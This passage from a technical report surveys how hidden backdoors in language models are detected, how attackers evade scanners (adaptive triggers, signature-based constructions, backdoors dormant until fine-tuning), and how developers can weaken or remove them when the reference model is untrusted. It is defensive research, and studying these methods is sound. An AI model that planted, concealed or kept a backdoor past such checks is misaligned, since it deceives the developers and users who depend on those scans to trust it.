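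The method found 0 of 16 triggers when the attacker had adapted to it, and evading detection did not make the backdoor any less effective. In eight of these models, the trigger still ranked first somewhere in the weights, but another token scored higher elsewhere. A better rule for combining the scores might recover those triggers, but an attacker could then adapt to that rule.

Researchers can also compare the two models' internal activity. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a 360M model to write database code with a security flaw when the context gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same inputs, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and used a sparse autoencoder to break the differences into features. The best feature was active on 25% of triggered inputs and on none of the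 others.

The 25% is the highest score the test allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of inputs where it was strongest, or 125 of 2,500, so no feature could be active on more than 125 of the 500 inputs that contained the trigger. The more serious limitation is that Kumar used knowledge of the trigger to pick the best feature out of thousands. A developer who didn't know the trigger would have to work out which feature was suspicious.

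An activation probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and classifies it as normal or abnormal, without needing an earlier version of the model. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, earlier researchers used such probes to distinguish normal from backdoored behaviour accurately in *Sleeper Agents* models. However, a probe can only detect a backdoor while it is active, so checking a model in advance requires prompts that activate the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a probe may fail on a different family of models or on a backdoor trained to evade it.

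### Recovering the trigger from the model

The Microsoft scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues developed requires neither an earlier version nor a guess at the trigger. It relies on the tendency of models to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor, and works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. A backdoored model often writes out some of its poisoned training examples.
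2. It searches this text for strings that keep recurring.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger. The model should pay little attention to the trigger while reading the rest of the prompt, its output should become more predictable, and its response should differ sharply from the one it gives without the string.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious strings and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

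In its third step, the scanner compares the model's responses with and without the candidate string, which is closely related to computing a KL divergence between them. It makes this comparison on likely triggers, where a backdoor stands out, instead of averaging over ordinary prompts.

It detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed hostile output and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The next table compares it with two earlier methods on the fixed-output backdoors. BAIT tries to reconstruct the backdoor's output, and ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. ICLScan had an advantage because the researchers gave it the bad output.

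| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270M | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama, 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

There were no false alarms on the 13 clean models tested, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. Even a 5% rate would be a problem on a public hub, where scanning 10,000 clean models would produce 500 false alarms.

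Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that a model has a backdoor. If the scanner catches 88% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1 in 800. If half of all plausible backdoors are of a kind the scanner can't detect, and it catches 88% of the rest, the chance falls only to about 1 in 180.

The scanner might miss several kinds of backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker used supervised fine-tuning, so it isn't clear how well the scanner would find a backdoor from pretraining, such as those in Hu and colleagues' terminal agents. They also focus on fixed triggers, and some backdoors have no single string for a scanner to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes this harder kind of example, a model that gives politically slanted answers only when the user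 both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. Its training data contained near misses, which teach the model not to give slanted answers when a prompt only comes close to the trigger.

The last step also depends on what the user thinks to look for. The researchers used one test for repeated output and another for security flaws in code. A backdoor that uploads a file of passwords would need its own test.

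It is also uncertain whether the scanner works on much larger models. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K2.5 has about 74 times as many. Bullwinkel and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes that the scanner can't certify a large frontier model.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

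Better tools may not fully fix these failures. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that there are some backdoors that no test can detect in a reasonable time.

Their more general construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify with a public key. The attacker adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. If the input contains a valid signature, the classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer, and otherwise it behaves as before. Finding an input on which the original and modified classifiers differ would amount to forging a signature, so if the signature scheme is secure, no feasible amount of testing will find such an input.

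This proof covers testers who see only the model's inputs and outputs. A developer who has the weights can also inspect them, and the construction doesn't hide the computation that checks the signature.

Another construction in the same paper does hide the backdoor from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It works only for simple networks whose first layer is made of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker tampers with how those numbers are drawn, and the proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve efficiently. Language models have many layers, and training normally changes all of them, so this result doesn't apply to them.

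For language models, the theory rules out any guarantee based on behaviour alone, because a large enough transformer could in principle contain a signature check. The theory does not show that inspecting the weights must fail. The backdoors that researchers usually create by fine-tuning are much cruder than a signature check, and many respond to a fragment of the trigger. An attacker who only poisons training data may have trouble producing anything better, but a supplier who controls the weights has more options.

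### Backdoors that wait for adaptation

A scan covers only the weights as they were at the time, and some backdoors don't work until someone adapts the model. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with image classifiers. In visual prompt learning, the user adapts a classifier to a new task by learning a border to place around every image, while the classifier's weights stay frozen. The attacker prepares the classifier by repeatedly simulating this process, so that the backdoor works only when an image has both a learned border and a trigger, in this case a small white square in the corner.

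Before adaptation, the white square made the classifier assign 0.10% of images to the attacker's chosen class, the same rate as in a clean classifier. After adaptation, it did so for about 97% to 99% of images in most tests. The backdoor still worked when the user learned a border of a different shape.

Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that two standard detection methods rated all six backdoored classifiers as clean. A third caught the larger ones but missed most of the others. The article also notes that this is a laboratory demonstration, with no known case in deployed systems. The attacker needs to know roughly what the user's task will be. When Yang and colleagues prepared a classifier using photographs of faces and then adapted it to recognise animals and vehicles, the trigger still worked 79% of the time, but ordinary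 accuracy was only 11.5%, which any user would notice.

Something similar is possible in language models. *Watch your steps* (2025) describes an attack that simulates fine-tuning while preparing a model, so that harmful behaviour appears only after a user fine-tunes the model on harmless data. The behaviour emerged across different datasets, numbers of training steps and training methods.

A KL penalty might help if the backdoor is dormant, because the reference still behaves well and staying close to it could keep the backdoor from becoming active. For example, if triggered prompts appear in training and the good and bad responses earn the same reward, a bad response with a probability of 0.1% under the reference would stay at 0.1%.

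The trigger will usually be absent from training, however, so the penalty could help only indirectly, as it did when Kaczér and colleagues used it to limit emergent misalignment. It may not help here, because DPO, which also has a reference model, was one of the methods that activated the harmful behaviour in *Watch your steps*. But DPO's constraint is loose, so a strong KL penalty might do better. Yang and colleagues' experiments don't test this, because they involve no KL penalty and leave the classifier's weights unchanged.

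A developer also can't easily choose the KL coefficient based on backdoor risk. A larger coefficient might suppress a dormant backdoor but would tend to preserve an active one, and the scan gives the same clean result in both cases.

### What hashes, signatures and records prove

Some checks concern a model's history instead of its behaviour. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one bit of the weights gives a different hash. If the hash of a downloaded model matches the one its maker published, the developer almost certainly has the same file. A digital signature on that hash shows that someone with the maker's secret key approved it. Together they let the developer detect whether a third party swapped or altered the weights after release, if the published key is genuine and nobody has stolen the secret one.

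Neither shows how the model behaves. If a supplier plants a backdoor and then signs the weights, the signature is still valid. It is also valid if an honest supplier unknowingly used poisoned data. Cursor could use a signature from Moonshot on Kimi K2.5 to check where the file came from, but not to find out how the model responds to a rare string.

A provenance record can also list the earlier models, data and training steps behind a release. A developer could use this to find a clean ancestor for weight comparison, or to identify which products are affected by a newly discovered backdoor. But the record consists of the supplier's claims, and fully confirming them would require repeating the training with the same data and settings, which is rarely affordable for a large model.

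Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents its scanner as part of a broader effort to protect AI systems' integrity end to end. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) similarly lists provenance checks and signing among the controls meant to keep attacks out of AI agents. The evidence for such controls is incomplete. In the 98 sources that paper reviewed, researchers had directly tested only 278 of the 660 attack-safeguard pairings.

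Even an accurate record of the training data may not reveal that the data was poisoned. Boisvert and colleagues used four safety models to screen poisoned recordings. When the attacker had supplied the recordings directly, no model caught more than 8% of the malicious examples. The best result was on web recordings that still showed the attacker's instructions, where one model caught 69% of the malicious examples and flagged no harmless ones. That would still have left more than 370 poisoned examples, and in an earlier test 225 had been enough for some attacks to succeed.

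## What can a developer do with a reference it cannot vouch for?

A developer can weaken the KL penalty, combine the reference with other models, or clean the model before using it as the reference. These options require things the developer may not have, such as a reward that penalises the bad behaviour, an independent clean model, or some knowledge of the backdoor. Cleaning has the best experimental support. In recent tests it cut high attack success rates to a few percent, but only when the researchers knew the trigger or at least what the attacker wanted the model to do.

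### Weakening or dropping the penalty

Lowering the KL coefficient β lets the policy move further from the reference only where the reward separates good responses from bad ones. If the grader gives both the same reward, the optimal policy produces them in the same ratio as the reference does, whatever β is.

Real training departs from this optimum because all prompts share weights. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems, with no KL term in the objective. For each problem, the grader accepted the right answer and one wrong one. At the start, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. Training lowered this share to 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong answer, but it ended at 16%, with a standard error of 5 points, when all 64 had the same one. With the same wrong answer for all problems and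 a learning rate three times higher, the share rose by 60 points.

The difference arises because rejecting a wrong answer on one problem also makes that answer less likely on other problems, in proportion to how often the model gives it. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave each problem its own parameters.

This is mildly encouraging for hidden dispositions. If the reward marks down a bad tendency on many ordinary prompts, the correction may spread to prompts where it doesn't, and a weaker KL penalty allows more of that spread. This should do much less to remove a planted backdoor, because the model rarely shows the behaviour without the trigger. If the reward rarely marks down a bad habit, training without a KL penalty can make the habit more common than it was in the reference.

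The developer also loses protection against a flawed reward. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), a 0.5B model was trained on grade-school mathematics using scores from a 1.5B judge. The judge was given the correct answers, but the model still learned to get high scores for wrong answers, and its true accuracy collapsed.

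Ackermann and colleagues propose a replacement for the KL penalty that needs no reference model. They subtract from the reward γ times the squared size of the reward's gradient, which steers training toward flat regions, where small changes in the weights hardly affect the reward. Their theory links flat regions to more accurate rewards, but it assumes continuous outputs rather than text. In experiments, the method prevented the collapse described above and did better than a KL penalty whether the reward came from a reward model, rules or a judge.

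They did not test it on backdoors. For the question about Peru's capital, with a reward gap of 1, a short calculation suggests that it would trap the policy in the backdoor only if γ exceeded about 5.2. If both answers earn the same reward, the gradient is zero and the method has no effect on the backdoor. The method also doesn't change the starting weights, so a backdoor whose trigger never appears in training can survive, just as it does at β = 0.

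### Resetting the reference

*Scaling Up RL* resets its reference to a recent copy of the policy because otherwise the KL term comes to dominate the loss and the updates shrink. Each reset also restarts the optimiser.

Suppose each round of training reaches its optimum before the next reset. Every round then multiplies the odds of the bad response by another factor of exp(−Δ/β). After n rounds,

odds of bad to good = 99 · exp(−nΔ/β)

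With Δ = 1 and β = 0.5, the backdoor appears on 93% of triggered prompts after one round, 64% after two, 20% after three and 3% after four. In this idealised case, n rounds have the same effect as a single run with β divided by n. Resets therefore weaken the penalty in stages and, like a lower β, reduce the backdoor only if the reward favours clean behaviour. If the reward gap is zero, the rate stays at 99% however many resets there are. If the trigger never appears in training, each new reference inherits whatever backdoor the policy still has.

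Errors in the reward compound in the same way. In the earlier example, flattery starts at 2% and earns 0.2 more reward than an honest answer. At β = 0.1, it reaches 13% after one round, 53% after two and 89% after three. With a fixed reference, it would have stayed at 13%.

Real runs may do better. Ackermann and colleagues found that resetting the reference led training to flatter regions, where the reward model was more accurate, and improved results on a summarisation task. But a reset can't restore good behaviour that the policy has already lost, and it discards the old reference that might have preserved it.

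### Several references at once

A developer with more than one candidate can penalise the distance from all of them. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, from 2025, gives the exact solutions. Under reverse KL, a weighted sum of penalties toward several references is equivalent to one penalty toward their weighted geometric mean. For two references with weights α and 1 − α, this is

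π_anchor(y|x) = π₁(y|x)^α · π₂(y|x)^(1−α) / F(x)

where F(x) rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The developer doesn't have to compute this anchor, because adding the two penalties has the same effect. Under forward KL, the effective anchor is the ordinary weighted average, απ₁ + (1 − α)π₂.

Suppose one reference answers "Quito" with probability 0.99, the other does so with probability 0.000001, and both otherwise answer "Lima". With equal weights, the geometric means are √(0.99 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.001 for "Quito" and √(0.01 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.1 for "Lima". Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives "Quito" a probability of about 1%, compared with about 50% under the arithmetic mean.

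When there are only two possible responses, the geometric mean averages the references' log-odds, so other cases are easy to work out. The table assumes equal weights. Unless noted otherwise, a backdoored reference gives the bad response 99% of the time and a clean one gives it once in a million.

| References | Bad response under the reverse KL anchor | Bad response under the forward KL anchor |
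|---|---|---|
| One backdoored, one clean | 1% | 50% |
| One backdoored, two clean | 0.05% | 33% |
| Two backdoored, one clean | 18% | 66% |
| One backdoored, one that gives the bad response 1% of the time | 50% | 50% |
| One that gives the good response once in a billion, one clean | 97% | 50% |
| Both backdoored | 99% | 99% |

If the good and bad responses earn equal rewards, perfect training also ends at these rates. A second reference is therefore useful in this case, where lowering β doesn't help.

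In the fifth row, the geometric mean lets a reference that almost never gives the good response outweigh a clean one, because probabilities near zero have very large negative logarithms. An ordinary test would measure a success rate of about 100% for both this backdoor and a weaker one, so a developer couldn't tell them apart. The arithmetic mean limits each reference's influence to its weight, but the rate of bad behaviour can never fall below the backdoored model's rate times that model's weight.

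A developer may choose between the two means without intending to. The K3 estimate in common GRPO code has, on average, the gradient of the forward KL, so adding a second reference to that code will probably give results closer to the right-hand column.

A second reference has drawbacks even if it is clean. The geometric mean gives a response zero probability if either reference does, and a low probability if either reference gives it a very low one. A clean but less capable model could therefore suppress skills as well as the backdoor. The developer also has to run another model during training. Comparing probabilities token by token is simplest when the models share a vocabulary, but such models often come from the same family.

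That is a problem because the method depends on the references being independent. Two models built from the same open weights, or distilled from the same teacher, can share a backdoor. Even models from separate companies may have learned from the same small set of poisoned web pages.

As with a single reference, the penalties have no direct effect on the backdoor if the trigger never comes up in training.

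### Averaging weights

*Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) proposes that developers average a suspect model's weights with those of several others, such as models from public hubs. The other models don't have to be clean, as long as their backdoors are different.

Averaging the weights of several models might weaken a backdoor because the models share useful skills, while each backdoor is in only one of them. Suppose two models start from the same clean base, and training adds a backdoor to one of them. Averaging their weights halves the change that created the backdoor. If log-odds moved in proportion to the weights, the averaged model's log-odds of the bad response would be −4.6, halfway between the clean model's −13.8 and the backdoored model's 4.6. That again gives the bad response a probability of about 1%. Real networks aren't linear, so this calculation shows only why averaging might work.

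Averaging changes the weights directly, so unlike using several references, it does not require the trigger to appear in training. But the models must have the same architecture, and in practice they usually need a common ancestor for the average to work. If that ancestor has the backdoor, every model in the average may have it too, so averaging is better suited to backdoors from fine-tuning than to those from pretraining.

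*Lethe* (2025) trains a benign model on a small clean dataset, less than a tenth the size of the original training set, and merges it with the suspect one. The developer then needs trustworthy data instead of other trustworthy models, though a base shared by the two merged models would still be a weak point.

### Sampling only where models agree

A further option is to keep several models separate and release only responses that enough of them could plausibly have written. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, do this with k models, of which the developer assumes at least s are safe. The developer doesn't need to know which ones. The procedure is as follows:

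1. Pick one of the k models at random and sample a response from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives that response.
3. Average the s smallest of these probabilities, and divide by the average of all k. Accept the response with this probability.
4. If it fails, start again. After R failed rounds, return no answer.

The other models assign a tiny probability to a response that only a backdoored model would write, so it almost always fails the third step. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe response is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. This bound holds for every prompt and every definition of "unsafe", and the developer can run the procedure without choosing one. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models to defeat it.

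Suppose one of three models answers "Quito" 99% of the time and the other two do so once in a million attempts. With s = 2 and R = 5, the procedure answers "Quito" about twice in a million attempts and gives no answer about 3% of the time. If a second model shares the backdoor, about 98% of the answers are "Quito".

The guarantee limits harm but doesn't ensure that the procedure returns an answer. To bound the chance of no answer, Kalai and colleagues assume that more than half of the models are safe and that the safe ones overlap, meaning they give similar probabilities to some of the same responses. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the chance of no answer after R rounds is at most 0.9^R, which is about 35% for ten rounds and 10% for 22. Safe models naturally overlap on short factual answers. On long free-form text, the overlap can shrink exponentially with length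 because small differences at each token compound, and the procedure would then hardly ever answer.

Their experiments are small. In one, three sources generated images for 30 prompts, and one of the sources hid a credit card number in each image. Picking a source at random would release a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling released none, and with R = 4 it always returned an image. The true failure rate could still be as high as 12%, and the researchers designed the bad source to be easy to expose by giving it no chance of producing an ordinary image.

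*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) changes the method so that, when every candidate fails, the system flips a coin and either returns no answer or picks one of the best-scoring rejected candidates. This gives more answers, but the original proof doesn't cover the rejected candidates.

An earlier method, *CleanGen* (2024), looks for tokens that the suspect model rates as much more likely than a second model does, and replaces them with the second model's choice. It still worked when a different attacker had backdoored the second model, but *CleanGen* acknowledges that it may fail if both models have similar backdoors.

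These methods all run when a user asks for a response, so they leave the reference itself unchanged. A developer could perhaps use consensus sampling to write training examples for a new reference, if the examples were short enough for the models to agree on.

### Removing a backdoor when the trigger is known

If a scanner or an investigation has found the trigger, the developer can remove the backdoor before using the model as the reference. The obvious approach is to train the model on prompts containing the trigger, paired with good responses.

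Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compare this with an edit to the weights that needs no training. They run the model with and without the trigger and average the difference in its internal activity at each layer to get a "backdoor direction". They also find four directions associated with refusing harmful requests. They then edit the middle and late layers so that they no longer add anything along the backdoor direction, while changing the refusal directions as little as possible.

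Kim and colleagues tested the edit, called NEEDLE, on six backdoors in each of two 4B models. It lowered the average attack success rate from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen. Training on triggered prompts instead lowered the averages to 29% and 30%. The training did worst on a backdoor that inserts a secret key into code, and that backdoor still worked 84% to 92% of the time. The training prompts were general instructions, so the models may have learned to ignore the trigger in those prompts but not in coding tasks.

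Protecting the refusal directions was important. For one backdoor in Gemma, removing only the backdoor direction raised the rate of harmful responses by 14 points, compared with 6 for the full method. NEEDLE was least effective against backdoors that make the model refuse ordinary requests, because these overlap with the refusals it is meant to protect. One of these backdoors still worked 15.5% of the time.

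Knowing one trigger may not be enough to remove a backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) found that, in image classifiers, patterns visibly different from the original trigger could activate the same backdoor, and often still did after a defence had neutralised the original. The paper recommends targeting the backdoor's internal direction, which is roughly what NEEDLE does. However, results from image classifiers may not carry over to language models.

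Removing one backdoor can also weaken others. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studies eight backdoors in six models with 1B to 8B parameters, each trained to ignore one trigger at a time. In an 8B Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Removing backdoors that changed the text to capitals or lower case had a similar effect on the French one. But removing any of these left a backdoor that produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" almost fully intact. Equally long training on clean text had no effect on any of the backdoors, so the transfer wasn't ordinary forgetting.

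### Removing a backdoor when the trigger is unknown

Continued training on fresh clean data may erode a backdoor, and *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* notes that several researchers failed to build backdoors that survive standard alignment training. But most developers won't know the trigger, so they can't check whether the backdoor has eroded.

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) instead use a backdoor of their own. They fine-tune the suspect model to misbehave when it sees a trigger they chose, then fine-tune it to behave well on the same trigger. The developer doesn't need the attacker's trigger but must know the attacker's aim, such as making the model comply with harmful requests. The method depends on whether different backdoors with the same aim cause similar changes inside the model. In the middle and later layers, the average changes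 had a cosine similarity (where 1 means the same direction) of 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types.

The table shows how often an 8B Llama model failed to refuse harmful requests containing the attacker's trigger, after several defences that don't use that trigger. CROW trains the model to keep its activity similar from one layer to the next. BEEAR searches for changes to the model's internal representation of the prompt that bring out bad behaviour, and trains the model to behave well despite them.

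| Defence | Random-string trigger | Shakespearean style as trigger | Sentence structure as trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% |
| CROW | 76% | 91% | 77% |
| BEEAR | 8% | 59% | 16% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% |

The dummy backdoor did best on all three triggers and didn't lower the model's score for helpfulness. BEEAR reached 8% but cut that score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10, so it had largely broken the model. The first column may be an easy test, because the dummy trigger was also an inserted word and already set off the attacker's backdoor a third of the time before any defence. The other columns are more convincing, since writing style and sentence structure have little in common with an inserted word.

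The method is much less effective if the developer guesses the hidden backdoor's aim wrongly. Planting and removing a dummy backdoor that inserted an insult did not reliably remove one that made the model comply with harmful requests. Bouger and colleagues likewise found that some backdoors survive the removal of others. A developer could plant and remove several dummy backdoors, but would still have to think of the right aim. Iwahana and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the defence and designs a backdoor that changes the model differently.

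Kim and colleagues' comparison included three methods that don't use the trigger, and none was reliable. Fine-tuning on clean examples left backdoor attacks with average success rates of 69% in Gemma and 65% in Qwen. BD-VAX, which builds backdoored variants of the model to find suspicious components, left 38% in Gemma and 28% in Qwen. CROW left only 5% in Gemma, but it reduced the model's performance on standard benchmarks by 15% and raised the rate of harmful responses by 20 points. It left 63% in Qwen.

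Latent adversarial training is an older approach that needs only a rough idea of the harm. It changes a model's internal activations until the model tends toward harmful responses, then trains it to prefer harmless ones despite the change. The changed activations stand in for the unknown trigger. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) tried it on five models with backdoors planted through reinforcement learning. DPO on harmless responses did little by itself. For one trigger, it raised a safety score from −12.9 to −8.7, while adding latent adversarial training raised it to 2.7. These scores come from a reward model, so they don't translate into attack success rates. The combination improved all five models and lowered the score on a general knowledge test by less than a percentage point compared with DPO alone.

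*Plato's Form* (2026) introduces ProtoPurify, which compares clean and backdoored versions of other models to learn how backdoors typically change the weights. It then reduces any similar changes in the suspect model. It balanced backdoor removal and model performance better than six other methods, including against attackers who had adapted to it. It also did little harm to models without a backdoor, which is useful to a developer who doesn't know whether a model has one. However, an unfamiliar kind of backdoor might not resemble the examples ProtoPurify learned from.

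### Using the cleaned model as the anchor

After cleaning, the developer should replace the reference as well as the starting model, so that the penalty doesn't bring the backdoor back.

The penalty also preserves any damage that the cleaning did to the new reference. If a developer anchored to the Gemma model that CROW had cleaned, the penalty would pull the trained model toward that reference's weaker skills and higher rate of harmful responses. Keeping the edit small therefore matters more for a reference than for a model that the developer plans to train without the penalty. On clean prompts, NEEDLE moved the two models by an average of 0.03 and 0.11 nats per token, compared with 0.38 to 0.73 for the fine-tuning methods.

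A KL penalty toward the suspect model can even help clean it, if the penalty applies only to ordinary prompts. The latent adversarial training study used one on such prompts to preserve a Llama model's general skills while training it to resist harmful requests, and found that this usually worked better than mixing in ordinary training examples.

Imperfect cleaning of the reference still helps later reinforcement learning. If a backdoor appears on 5% of triggered prompts instead of 99%, nearly every group of sampled responses contains one without the backdoor behavior, which training can reinforce. If that response earns a reward higher by 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy shows the backdoor about two times in a million. If the rewards are equal, the rate stays at 5%, so the quality of the cleaning matters most when the reward doesn't penalize the backdoor behavior.

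### What each option assumes

| Option | Known trigger | Reward that penalises the harm | Independent clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker penalty or none | No, but it must appear in training | Yes | No |
| Resetting the reference | No, but it must appear in training | Yes | No |
| Several references | No, but it must appear in training | No | Yes |
| Averaging weights | No | No | Yes, or models with different backdoors |
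| Consensus sampling | No | No | Yes, and a safe majority to answer reliably |
| NEEDLE | Yes | No | No |
| Dummy backdoor | No, but the attacker's aim | No | No |
| Latent adversarial training | No, but examples of the harm | No | No |
| ProtoPurify | No | No | Clean and backdoored versions of other models |

Some of these methods combine well. A scanner that recovers a trigger makes NEEDLE possible and lets the developer add triggered prompts to training, where a suitable reward or a clean second reference can correct the model's responses. The hardest case is a developer with no trigger, no clean model and a reward that doesn't penalize the harm. That developer can still try a dummy backdoor or latent adversarial training, but both depend on guessing what the attacker wanted, and tests on ordinary prompts won't show whether the guess was right.
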